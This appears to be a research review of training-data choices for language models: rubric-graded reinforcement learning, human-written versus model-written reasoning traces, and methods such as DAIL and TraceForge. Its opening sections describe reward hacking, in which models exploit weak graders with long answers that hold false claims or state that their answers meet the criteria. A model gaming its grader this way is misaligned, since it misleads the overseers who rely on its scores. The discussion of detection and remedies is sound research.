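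Before training, the weak grader agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the stronger grader agreed on 92% of both. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its own grader. This is the share that the whole panel rejected:

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
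| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A grader that is right about four-fifths of the time can give most of its new credit wrongly by the end of training, because training reinforces whatever earns points, including answers the grader has misjudged. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

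The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example; they credited a statement that the answer only implied; or they accepted something on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

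Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. In medicine, when the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.1 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

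The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being accurate or leaving something out. A model can meet many inclusion criteria by writing more, and the trained model's longer answers also contained more false claims. Physicians' rubrics for HealthBench have a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on inclusion. An expert can list what a good answer needs much more easily than every way an answer could go wrong. Adding pitfall criteria, which penalise mistakes, may not be enough if a model writes them, since removing such criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* made no difference to the trained model's score.

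The judges without rubrics were also models and may have their own biases, for example against long answers. Each training run was done only once. But the panel's preference for the untrained model appeared in all four main runs, and was weaker with the stronger grader.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder form of exploitation, in which models learned to write that their answers were correct or met the criteria. The researchers found such answers by searching for typical phrases, then had a model regrade them with instructions not to reward these claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In one run, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of the questions. The rubric could no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones on those questions, so it provided no further training signal.

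One remedy in that paper is to make the grader quote the passage that meets each criterion, and then check the quotation. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts. A model simulates how a student might exploit the criteria, and the method then revises them to catch the defects. Other methods update the rubric during training, but only after the student has found a weakness.

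Developers can also stop training before exploitation outweighs real improvement, but they can't use the training grader's own scores to decide when. In the Scale AI experiments, the weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off or begun to fall. The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the student learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. It closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

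## Training on reasoning written by people

In the HealthBench comparison of training methods, copying expert answers gave the lowest score. Human-written solutions had looked more promising in earlier experiments. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 primary-school mathematics problems. People wrote both the problems and the solutions, with instructions to explain their work as fully as possible in their own style. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution goes step by step from 8 dozen cookies to 96 cookies to 6 cookies per person.

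A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the full solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning on the final answers alone. Part of this difference arose because the model trained on final answers also had to answer the test problems without writing any working. People wrote all the solutions, so the experiment couldn't show whether people are the best source of reasoning steps.

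Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this by training on the same questions with answers from different sources. They used up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, common sense and programming. They fine-tuned two small models on answers written by people, by GPT-4 or by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4's answers gave better results than human ones in all ten combinations of dataset and student, and Claude's did in nine, though some differences were below one percentage point. These are the scores for Mistral-7B:

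| Dataset | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Algebra | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| Common sense | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% |

The human answers also did more damage to other skills. Training on human algebra solutions lowered Mistral's GSM8K score from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions raised it from 41.3% to 55.3%.

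Models' more detailed explanations may be part of the reason, but Ren and colleagues suggest that familiarity matters as well. GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones. But when the researchers had GPT-4 expand the human solutions into detailed steps while keeping their style, the results were even longer than GPT-4's own solutions and raised Mistral only to 22.3%. Before training, both student models gave model-written answers a higher probability than human ones, which means the model-written answers were closer to the students' own distributions.

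### Fifty problems in four versions

The human answers in those datasets are short written solutions. The competition solvers in the experiment by Du and colleagues instead tried to record their thinking. Their solutions averaged about 2,700 tokens, far more than a textbook would print. The researchers then revised the solutions to the same 50 problems three times, which gave four versions:

1. The solvers documented their thoughts in detail, in whatever form they liked.
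2. Headings marked the phases of the search, such as "Let's restate the problem", "But wait..." for an obstacle, and "Let's try another approach".
3. A new part near the beginning tried special cases or a much simpler problem, a teaching technique that the researchers call "going back to the first grade".
4. The steps appeared in the order in which someone might discover them, with no conclusion placed before its reasons.

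The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on each version. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on traces for the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer. The test was 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt (pass@1) and the accuracy of the most common answer among the 64:

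| Training data | Single attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw examples | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| QwQ traces | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Larger non-reasoning model, for comparison | 11.7% | 16.1% |

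The larger model was Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, tested without further training. A model trained on only twenty QwQ traces beat it, scoring 17.1% on single attempts. None of the human versions scored nearly as high, and the revisions didn't help.

With version 1, the most common answer was right on 39 of the 256 problems (last column), nearly as many as for the larger model, although a typical single attempt was right on only 14. The model trained on human traces could still find many of the answers, but not reliably.

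Having a model edit the human solutions improved the single-attempt scores. The editor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was told to keep the original text and add moments of doubt and checking. A second instruction, to cut repetition, shortened the average solution from 3,171 tokens to 1,367. The added checks probably didn't cause the improvement, because when the researchers used the same two instructions on nearly 5,000 solutions from a non-reasoning model, editing raised the score after training by less than one point. Editing did make the human solutions more alike. This fits one explanation Du and colleagues propose, that several people had written the solutions in different styles and 50 examples are too few for a model to find the common pattern.

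The other proposed explanation is that people reconstruct their reasoning after solving a problem. Version 4 was meant to correct this, and it scored no better than version 1. But putting a finished solution into a plausible order doesn't recover the actual search, with its abandoned ideas and the reasons for abandoning them. A fairer test would record people while they work on the problem.

### What made the model's traces work

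Du and colleagues also varied the QwQ traces to find out which features mattered, always using 50 examples:

| QwQ traces used for training | Single attempt |
|---|---|
| Standard set | 19.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 21.2% |
| Common phrases such as "but wait" removed | 18.7% |
| Only hard problems | 19.4% |
| Only easy problems | 21.2% |
| Ten problems with five solutions each | 21.2% |
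| Average length about 2,400 tokens | 19.7% |
| Average length about 6,000 tokens | 23.3% |

Every variant did several times better than the human traces. This makes it unlikely that the human traces failed because they were too short, lacked the right phrases or covered the wrong problems. By ruling out other explanations, Du and colleagues conclude that the variants share an underlying structure that brings out reasoning, but they didn't identify that structure.

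The choice of training settings may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, on the QwQ traces and then used the best value for all the traces. The QwQ traces gave only 6.5% with a rate ten times higher and 8.5% with one ten times lower, so the human traces might also have given better results with settings chosen for them. QwQ also had the advantage of making 512 attempts at each problem, from which the researchers could select a correct one of suitable length.

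The paper gives no score for the base model without examples in its prompt, so it is unclear whether training on the human traces lowered the score or just failed to raise it. With 20 QwQ traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the base model scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on version 1.

Fifty examples can't teach much mathematics, so Du and colleagues interpret the gain from QwQ traces as a change in how the model approaches problems, using abilities it already had. The same traces did little for smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still scored below the comparison model, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored only slightly above it. The experiment therefore tests whether human traces can trigger reasoning in a capable model, not what a model might learn from thousands of them.

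### Written solutions against right and wrong model traces

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used larger training sets, but its human examples were mostly tidy written solutions. The researchers compared training on human solutions, on model traces that ended in the right answer, and on model traces that ended in the wrong one. Most of the model traces came from Gemma-2-27B, which attempted each problem 64 times. Where a problem had both right and wrong attempts, the researchers picked one of each at random.

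The tests were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human solutions. The table shows the highest accuracy that each student reached during training:

| Test and student | Human solutions | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
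| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
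| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

The sets of model traces were no larger than the human ones. For MATH, there were 7,500 human solutions and about 6,000 model traces of each kind. Gemma-2-2B and Llama learned little mathematics from the human solutions. After training on them, the models scored 17% and 19% on MATH, the same as they did without fine-tuning when given four worked examples in the prompt.

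Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception on the two mathematics tests, where human solutions worked at least as well as model traces. It already scored 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K before training, and Chandra and colleagues suggest that it had little left to gain. On the programming test, the advantage of model traces was larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B than for any other student.

The advantage of traces with wrong answers is less secure than the table suggests, because choosing the best point in each training run by its test score favours runs that fluctuate. Averaged over the whole run, Llama's accuracy on MATH was 17% with human solutions and 15% with wrong-answer traces. For Gemma-2-2B, however, the researchers repeated the MATH experiment with five random seeds, and the order held:

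| Training data for Gemma-2-2B | Mean of five runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 16.2% | 15.6–16.8% |
| Model traces, wrong answers | 18.3% | 17.4–19.2% |
| Model traces, right answers | 22.3% | 21.7–22.9% |

The intervals reflect differences between training runs, but not the choice of the 500 test problems. The order also held for almost every combination of batch size and learning rate that the researchers tried, so it doesn't depend on settings that suited only one kind of data.

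Training on reasoning traces that end in wrong answers can help because most of the steps before the answer may be right. The researchers read 10 traces with wrong answers and 10 with right answers, all from Gemma-2-27B. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor faults, while four of the right-answer traces had wrong reasoning.

On Countdown, where the same model generated both sets of traces, training on traces with right answers worked much better than training on traces with wrong ones. A solution to that task requires an exact sequence of operations, so a trace that misses the target gives the student model less to reuse.

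### How much the distribution gap explains

Chandra and colleagues tested the role of the gap more directly by having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions. It was to follow the same logical steps in its own words. A human solution to a problem about a random point in a square starts by explaining why the probability is the same as that of landing in a circle. The paraphrase tells the reader to "imagine a circle" and then makes the same calculation. Paraphrasing improved the results in every case shown here:

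| Test and student | Original human solutions | Paraphrased human solutions | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 28% | 29% |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 46% | 47% |

On MATH, paraphrases of the human solutions were the best training data for the 9-billion-parameter student model. The human solutions therefore contained useful mathematics that the student had trouble learning from the original wording.

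The measured gap hardly changed, though. When the researchers paraphrased the MATH solutions, perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) fell from 3.996 to 3.873, which is a drop in loss of only 0.03 per token. If a few very surprising tokens cause most of the harm, the average may miss the change that matters. Paraphrasing may also have helped in other ways, for example by making the style more uniform. In the paper's example, the paraphrase ends with a standard line giving the final answer, which the human solution lacks.

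Another test kept the text close to the student's own while making the reasoning worse. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B write solutions with invented formulas. One problem says that 32 gallons of lemonade need 24 lemons and asks how many lemons 4 gallons need. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed such solutions with right-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures:

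| Training data | Loss at the start of training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17% |
| No deliberately flawed traces | 0.57 | 23% |
| 25% flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

The starting loss was nearly the same for all the mixtures, but accuracy fell from 23% to 8%. Nonsense can be as easy for a model to predict as good reasoning. The human solutions did better than any mixture in which at least half the traces were flawed, despite their much higher loss. A low loss is therefore not enough to identify good training data, although it may help in choosing between equally sound texts.

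Correct reasoning traces don't necessarily make good training data either. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four kinds of trace for training models to answer questions about a passage. Traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy in three of the four student models. Summaries and explanations of those traces, which should be easier for a person to read, gave lower accuracy. Traces that a program built from the relevant facts were correct throughout, but they were among the worst, along with deliberately incorrect ones.

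### Students that can already reason

Both Du and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues started from base models. Several experiments from 2026 used models that had already been through post-training, which have more abilities that further training can damage. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions to 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The solutions came from an online community of problem solvers. The fine-tuned model did well on the problems it had seen, but worse than the original model on new ones.

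When training on expert solutions fails, Mendes and colleagues blame the steps these solutions skip and the search they leave out. A model that imitates such solutions tends to take the same shortcuts on new problems, where it can't justify them. These failures are more serious because expert solutions can be expensive. The researchers cite an estimate that one solution to a very hard problem could cost more than $1,000.

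The same paper shows that training a student model on text it wrote itself can also fail. When the researchers gave the model only the final answers and trained it on the solutions it wrote to reach them, it also became worse than before. The problems were too hard for the model to explain, even when it had the answers. In this case, the student needed the experts' ideas in a form it could learn from.

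*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using human reference solutions to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that is already strong at mathematics. With about 1,000 examples, training directly on the solutions made the model write text that was less probable under the original model. Having the model use the solutions to correct its own attempts avoided much of this shift and worked better.

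The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Weasel* (2026), which studies models that carry out tasks on websites, reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on traces from another model or annotation process can make training unstable. In some cases, the fine-tuned model performed worse than the original.

A gap can also appear when another model wrote the reasoning. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), reasoning models learned markedly more from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, although R1 was the stronger model. That seems to conflict with the good results from R1 traces in the passage-reading experiment. Perhaps copying a strong model's reasoning helps a student model that has no settled way of reasoning, while a student that already has one must first unlearn it.

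These experiments extend the finding to newer training methods, but not to much larger models. The students in the 2026 mathematics experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, fewer than the student model Du and colleagues used. A leading model might assign higher probability to expert writing because it was trained on more of it. Imitation might also harm a leading model more, because it has developed its own way of working through much more reinforcement learning. We can't tell which of these possibilities is right from results on small students.

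### Medicine and moral reasoning

Human reasoning should be most valuable where models can't yet write good traces of their own. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with diagnosis in *MedCaseReasoning*, using clinicians' case reports from medical journals. A model turned each report into a description of the patient, a list of the clinicians' reasons and a final diagnosis. Four physicians checked 100 of the results and judged the reasoning faithful and relevant in 93%.

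In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson's disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The reasoning in the report rules out a return of the disease, a side effect of a transplant drug, and other medical conditions or drug use. The diagnosis was schizophrenia. An untrained Llama model addressed only the first of these possibilities and attributed the psychosis to the transplant.

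The researchers fine-tuned three small models on about 13,000 cases. They tested them on 897 other cases and on 302 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), none of which were in the training data. A model judged the answers:

| Student | Correct diagnosis | Clinicians' reasons mentioned | Correct diagnosis, NEJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% → 25% | 32% → 49% | 7% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% → 28% | 45% → 49% | 7% → 17% |
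| MedReason-8B | 25% → 30% | 41% → 52% | 17% → 18% |

MedReason-8B had already been trained on model-written medical reasoning, so the clinicians' reasoning added something beyond that on the main test. On the NEJM cases, its one-point gain with one attempt per case is well within the margin of error. The improvement was clearer with ten attempts, when it gave at least one correct diagnosis in 35% of cases instead of 30%.

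These results go against the pattern in mathematics, even though clinicians also write case reports after they know the diagnosis. One difference is that the students didn't copy the clinicians' text. Each student first rewrote the list of reasons as a continuous trace in its own words, with instructions to add no information. Another difference is the amount and kind of material. Thirteen thousand cases can teach a model which diseases to consider and what rules them out, while 50 mathematics solutions mainly show a style of working.

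Wu and colleagues didn't train on the diagnoses alone or on model-written traces for the same cases, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the clinicians' reasoning and how much from seeing thousands of difficult cases with their answers. The student models were also small, and stronger models were already much better at diagnosis. Without this training, OpenAI's o3 got 47% of the main test cases right in a single attempt.

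There is much less evidence of this kind for law and ethics. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies pay scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard moral questions. The post argues that model-written documents are less diverse than human ones and have recognisable turns of phrase. It suggests collecting perhaps two gigabytes of text or more, partly from recorded conversations, which are quicker to produce than essays.

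Two gigabytes of English is roughly 330 million words. Writing that much at 1,000 words an hour would take about 330,000 hours. Recording conversations at 9,000 words an hour would take about 37,000 hours, not counting editing.

The proposal depends on variety, but Du and colleagues suspect that variety was a weakness of their human-written traces. Both views can be right if varied arguments are useful and varied presentation is harmful. A Confucian scholar and a utilitarian could give different reasons in a similar format. But a model that rewrites moral reasoning into one style may also remove the differences in argument that the project paid for, and comparing answers with an answer key wouldn't detect the loss. The proposal also asks for a set of examples reserved for testing, which would be useful even if direct imitation worked badly, because testing doesn't require the model to copy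 the text.

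## Rewriting expert solutions so that a model can learn from them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only works on problems that the model sometimes solves. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem many times and compares the reward for each attempt with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the problem has no effect on the model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

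The hardest problems contribute the least to training, although the model has the most to learn from them. An expert's solution may be the only guide to such a problem, but training a model to copy expert solutions directly often makes it worse. Several methods instead have the model rewrite the solution as reasoning it might have produced itself.

### Working towards a known answer

These methods go back to STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model wrote reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the traces that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer, a step they called rationalization. They then fine-tuned the model on both kinds of trace, without the hints, and repeated the process.

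In the divisibility problem from the first section, a model whose attempts end in 46 would be given the correct answer, 40. It might use the difference of 6 to find its mistake, which was to subtract the overlap once instead of twice. Or it might write "52 − 6 = 46, and adjusting for the overlap gives 40", which reaches the answer without giving a reason for the adjustment. A check of the final answer would accept both solutions.

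According to Mendes and colleagues, rationalization works on simpler material such as GSM8K. It failed on their own competition problems, which were too hard for the model to explain.

### Giving the model the whole solution

Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), which Mendes and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses copies of a single model as student and teacher. The student sees only the problem. The teacher, which training doesn't change, also sees the expert's whole solution. Its instructions are to use the expert's method but reason as if solving the problem for the first time, to derive every intermediate result, and never to mention the solution.

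The main purpose of rewriting is to fill in steps that the expert skipped. One geometry solution in the paper uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it, and the rewritten version adds the proof. Rewritten solutions to competition problems were on average four times as long as the originals.

For the divisibility problem, an expert might write only this:

> By inclusion–exclusion, the count is 33 + 19 − 2 × 6 = 40.

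The teacher could expand it as follows:

> 99 = 3 × 33, so there are 33 multiples of 3 below 100. 95 = 5 × 19, so there are 19 multiples of 5. Numbers in both groups are multiples of 15, and 90 = 15 × 6, so there are 6 of them. Adding the groups gives 52, which counts each of the 6 twice. The question excludes them, so I subtract 6 twice and get 40.

Taking text directly from the teacher worked well for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family kept referring to the solution despite the instructions. They also corrected themselves less often than usual, since they already knew where the argument was going. For these models, the researchers used "mixed policy rollouts", which build the trace one token at a time:

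1. The student proposes a token.
2. The teacher calculates the probability that it would give to this token.
3. If the probability is at least τ, the token stays. Otherwise, the teacher draws a token from its own distribution.

The researchers set τ to 0.8. With invented probabilities, three moments in the example might look like this:

| Text so far | Student's token | Teacher's probability | Result |
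|---|---|---|---|
| "99 = 3 ×" | "33" | 0.99 | Token stays |
| "so I subtract 6" | "once" | 0.04 | Teacher draws, probably "twice" |
| "so there are 6 of them." | "Now" | 0.30 | Teacher draws, perhaps "Adding" |

The aim was to preserve the student's natural way of reasoning and use the teacher only where necessary. But at most one token can have a probability of 0.8 or more, so under this rule the student can only add a word that was already by far the teacher's most likely token. In the third row, for example, the harmless "Now" is lost. If the teacher gives its most likely token a probability of 0.85 and the student gives it 0.4, the mixed procedure produces it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.91. The published rule therefore makes the teacher's text more predictable rather than more like the student's. Mixed rollouts improved results for Qwen3-8B, perhaps because they removed some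 of the teacher's less likely phrases.

### Discouraging forced steps

A teacher model that is given the expert's results may use unjustified steps to reach them. In one rewritten solution, the model dropped the irrational part of a number it had derived, because only the rest matched the expert's answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would train the student model to take such steps too.

DAIL counters this with another frozen copy of the model, the negative reference. It receives the problem, the final answer and a list of intermediate results, but none of the explanation between them. In the example, a program would extract 33, 19, 2 and 6 from the expert's solution and give them to the negative reference along with the answer, 40. With only these numbers, the copy tends to skip the reasoning that connects them.

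Training then minimises this loss over the tokens of the rewritten trace:

loss = Σₜ [ KL(Sₜ ‖ Tₜ) − γ · KL(Sₜ ‖ Nₜ) ]

Sₜ, Tₜ and Nₜ are the probabilities that the student, the teacher and the negative reference give to every possible next token after the same preceding text. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference. The researchers tried twelve values of γ on 100 other competition problems and chose 0.1.

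For a single token, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to (T / N^γ)^(1/(1−γ)). Suppose one token continues the derivation and another jumps to the next result. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the negative reference assigns them 20% and 80%. The best student then assigns the first token about 65%, slightly more than the teacher does. Where the teacher and the negative reference agree, the best student matches them.

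### Results on mathematics

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) between 1985 and 2023 that it had failed to solve. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 669 olympiad problems with proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. The olympiad problems have no final answer to check, so ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't use them.

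The main measure was pass@128, which in these tests is the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems as hard as the last few in an AIME paper, different versions of the loss gave these results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | pass@128 |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Towards the teacher and away from the negative reference | 46.0% |
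| Towards the teacher only | 44.0% |
| Towards the negative reference | 38.1% |

The full method gained 5 points here, and 4.3 and 11.6 points on the two other mathematics tests. These are relative gains of between 12% and 22%. The paper's summary includes gains of "up to 31%" but does not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. It is probably relative, since none of the tabulated gains is close to 31 points. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 40% to about 52%.

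Five more problems out of 100 is a modest gain, and some of it may be luck. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so repeating the test could change the score by a few problems.

The training also improved pass@1, the success rate in a single attempt, much less than pass@128. On the harder tests, the models solved only about 5% of problems in one attempt, and their advantage over the untrained model grew with the number of attempts. The training mainly helped the model find a correct solution occasionally. This is useful if a program or another model can pick out the correct attempt, but less useful to someone who asks a question once.

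The alternatives, including direct fine-tuning and rationalization, did worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions gave high scores on the training problems but low scores on new ones, so rewriting alone was not enough.

Reinforcement learning on the 417 problems also lowered pass@k. It should have had no effect if every attempt had failed, but a few of the roughly 200,000 attempts (15 passes with 32 attempts per problem) succeeded. Mendes and colleagues think the model overfitted to these lucky successes. NuRL, a variant that gives the model hints when its attempts fail, did even worse, perhaps because the model came to depend on the hints. Training with GRPO on more than 40,000 other problems slightly raised pass@1 on some of the tests but lowered pass@k at high k.

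DAIL also used little computation. Once the solutions had been rewritten, each pass through the data took about 0.1 hours on one H100 chip, compared with at least 8.7 hours for GRPO.

For Qwen3-8B, the researchers limited how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After training on the olympiad proofs, it matched its earlier performance with a half to a quarter of the tokens. They also compared DAIL with distillation from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger reasoning model, using the same amount of text per example:

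| Reasoning limit (tokens) | DAIL, pass@128 | Distillation, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18% | 15% |
| 1,024 | 23% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 34% | 37% |
| 4,096 | 49% | 55% |

An expert's proofs were about as useful as a larger model's reasoning, except at the highest limit, where they were somewhat less useful. A developer that can copy a stronger model may not need the experts, so the method is more relevant to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to learn from.

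The student model must already be fairly capable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 24% at pass@128 on BeyondAIME both before and after training, and its single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. If a model cannot follow a problem even with the solution, its rewritten solution will be full of forced steps.

### Results outside mathematics

The researchers also tested the mathematics-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 34.1% to 35.1% for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, it changed by less than one percentage point at every reasoning limit, rising at three of them and falling at the highest.

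Pass@128 fell by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 and rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points for Qwen3, but this measure means little on a multiple-choice test. Random guessing among four options would almost certainly produce at least one right answer in 128 attempts. The results suggest that training on expert mathematics did not harm the models' performance on science questions, but they do not suggest that it improved their reasoning in general. Mendes and colleagues also report that the method works with training data from outside mathematics.

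### Answers without reasoning

Many datasets contain only answers or brief explanations, with no full solutions to rewrite. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on these datasets can stop it from reasoning, an effect that *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studied in four small models. Reasoning models normally write a trace in a separate block before their answer. If the training examples have no such block, a model can lower its loss by omitting the block.

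The researchers fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions paired with responses that contained an explanation and an answer, but no separate trace. Every 100 updates, they tested the models on chemistry, primary-school mathematics and programming, and counted how many responses included a valid trace. A trace was valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer, even if the reasoning was wrong.

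The share of responses with a valid trace could fall rapidly, while accuracy on those responses often remained high. Testing only the answers can therefore hide much of the change. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with a valid trace and 70% without one. If the share of responses with a valid trace falls from 95% to 30%, overall accuracy falls only from 89% to 76%. A developer who looked only at accuracy might think the model had become slightly worse at reasoning and miss that it had mostly stopped reasoning.

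Twist and colleagues found that a simple change to training prevented much of the decline. They did not compute the training loss on the part of each example where the reasoning was missing, so training no longer rewarded the model for leaving it out. This preserves the model's existing way of reasoning but doesn't teach it how an expert would have reasoned.

The same problem can arise with an expert's written solution if a developer uses it as the response and leaves the reasoning block empty. The model then learns the expert's mathematics but also learns to answer without reasoning first. This may explain why direct imitation sometimes fails with reasoning models, but it does not explain the failure of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no separate reasoning block.

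### Keeping the answer and adding new reasoning

Another approach is to keep the expert's answer or action and have a model write the reasoning. *Weasel* does this for models that use websites. Each step in its training data consists of a goal, a web page, the history so far, some reasoning and an action, such as clicking a button. The method discards the original reasoning, shows the action to the student (the model being trained) and has it write a reason for the action in its own style. It then trains the student to produce both the new reasoning and the action.

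If the goal is to find the cheapest keyboard in a shop and the expert clicked "Sort by price", the student might write that sorting will put the cheapest one at the top. This is STaR's rationalization applied to a single action, and it has a similar weakness, because the student will probably also invent a reason when the expert clicked the wrong button. The training data contained wrong actions, but *Weasel* includes a separate step that selects useful parts of each demonstration, which should remove some of these errors.

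On WebArena-Lite, a test on websites not in the training data, Qwen3-8B completed 16.4% of tasks before training, 17.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.2% after training with *Weasel*. The researchers call the new reasoning crucial for models of this kind. But *Weasel* also selected the most useful fifth of the data and shortened the web pages, so the gain can't all be due to the reasoning.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) isolated the effect of the reasoning better, although the answers came from AI models rather than human experts. Some companies now hide their models' reasoning and return only an answer or a short summary. Wang trained a generator to write the missing reasoning in the style of the Qwen family, by removing the reasoning from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max and having the generator restore it. A second model, the critic, learned to distinguish real reasoning from generated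 reasoning, and the generator then trained against it for five rounds.

Wang then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples of programming work. The answers came from Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL or Qwen3.8-Max. The student's scores on two sets of short programming tasks were as follows:

| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
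| *TraceForge* | Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| *TraceForge* | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.1% | 60.1% |
| Earlier generator (TraceInversion) | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |

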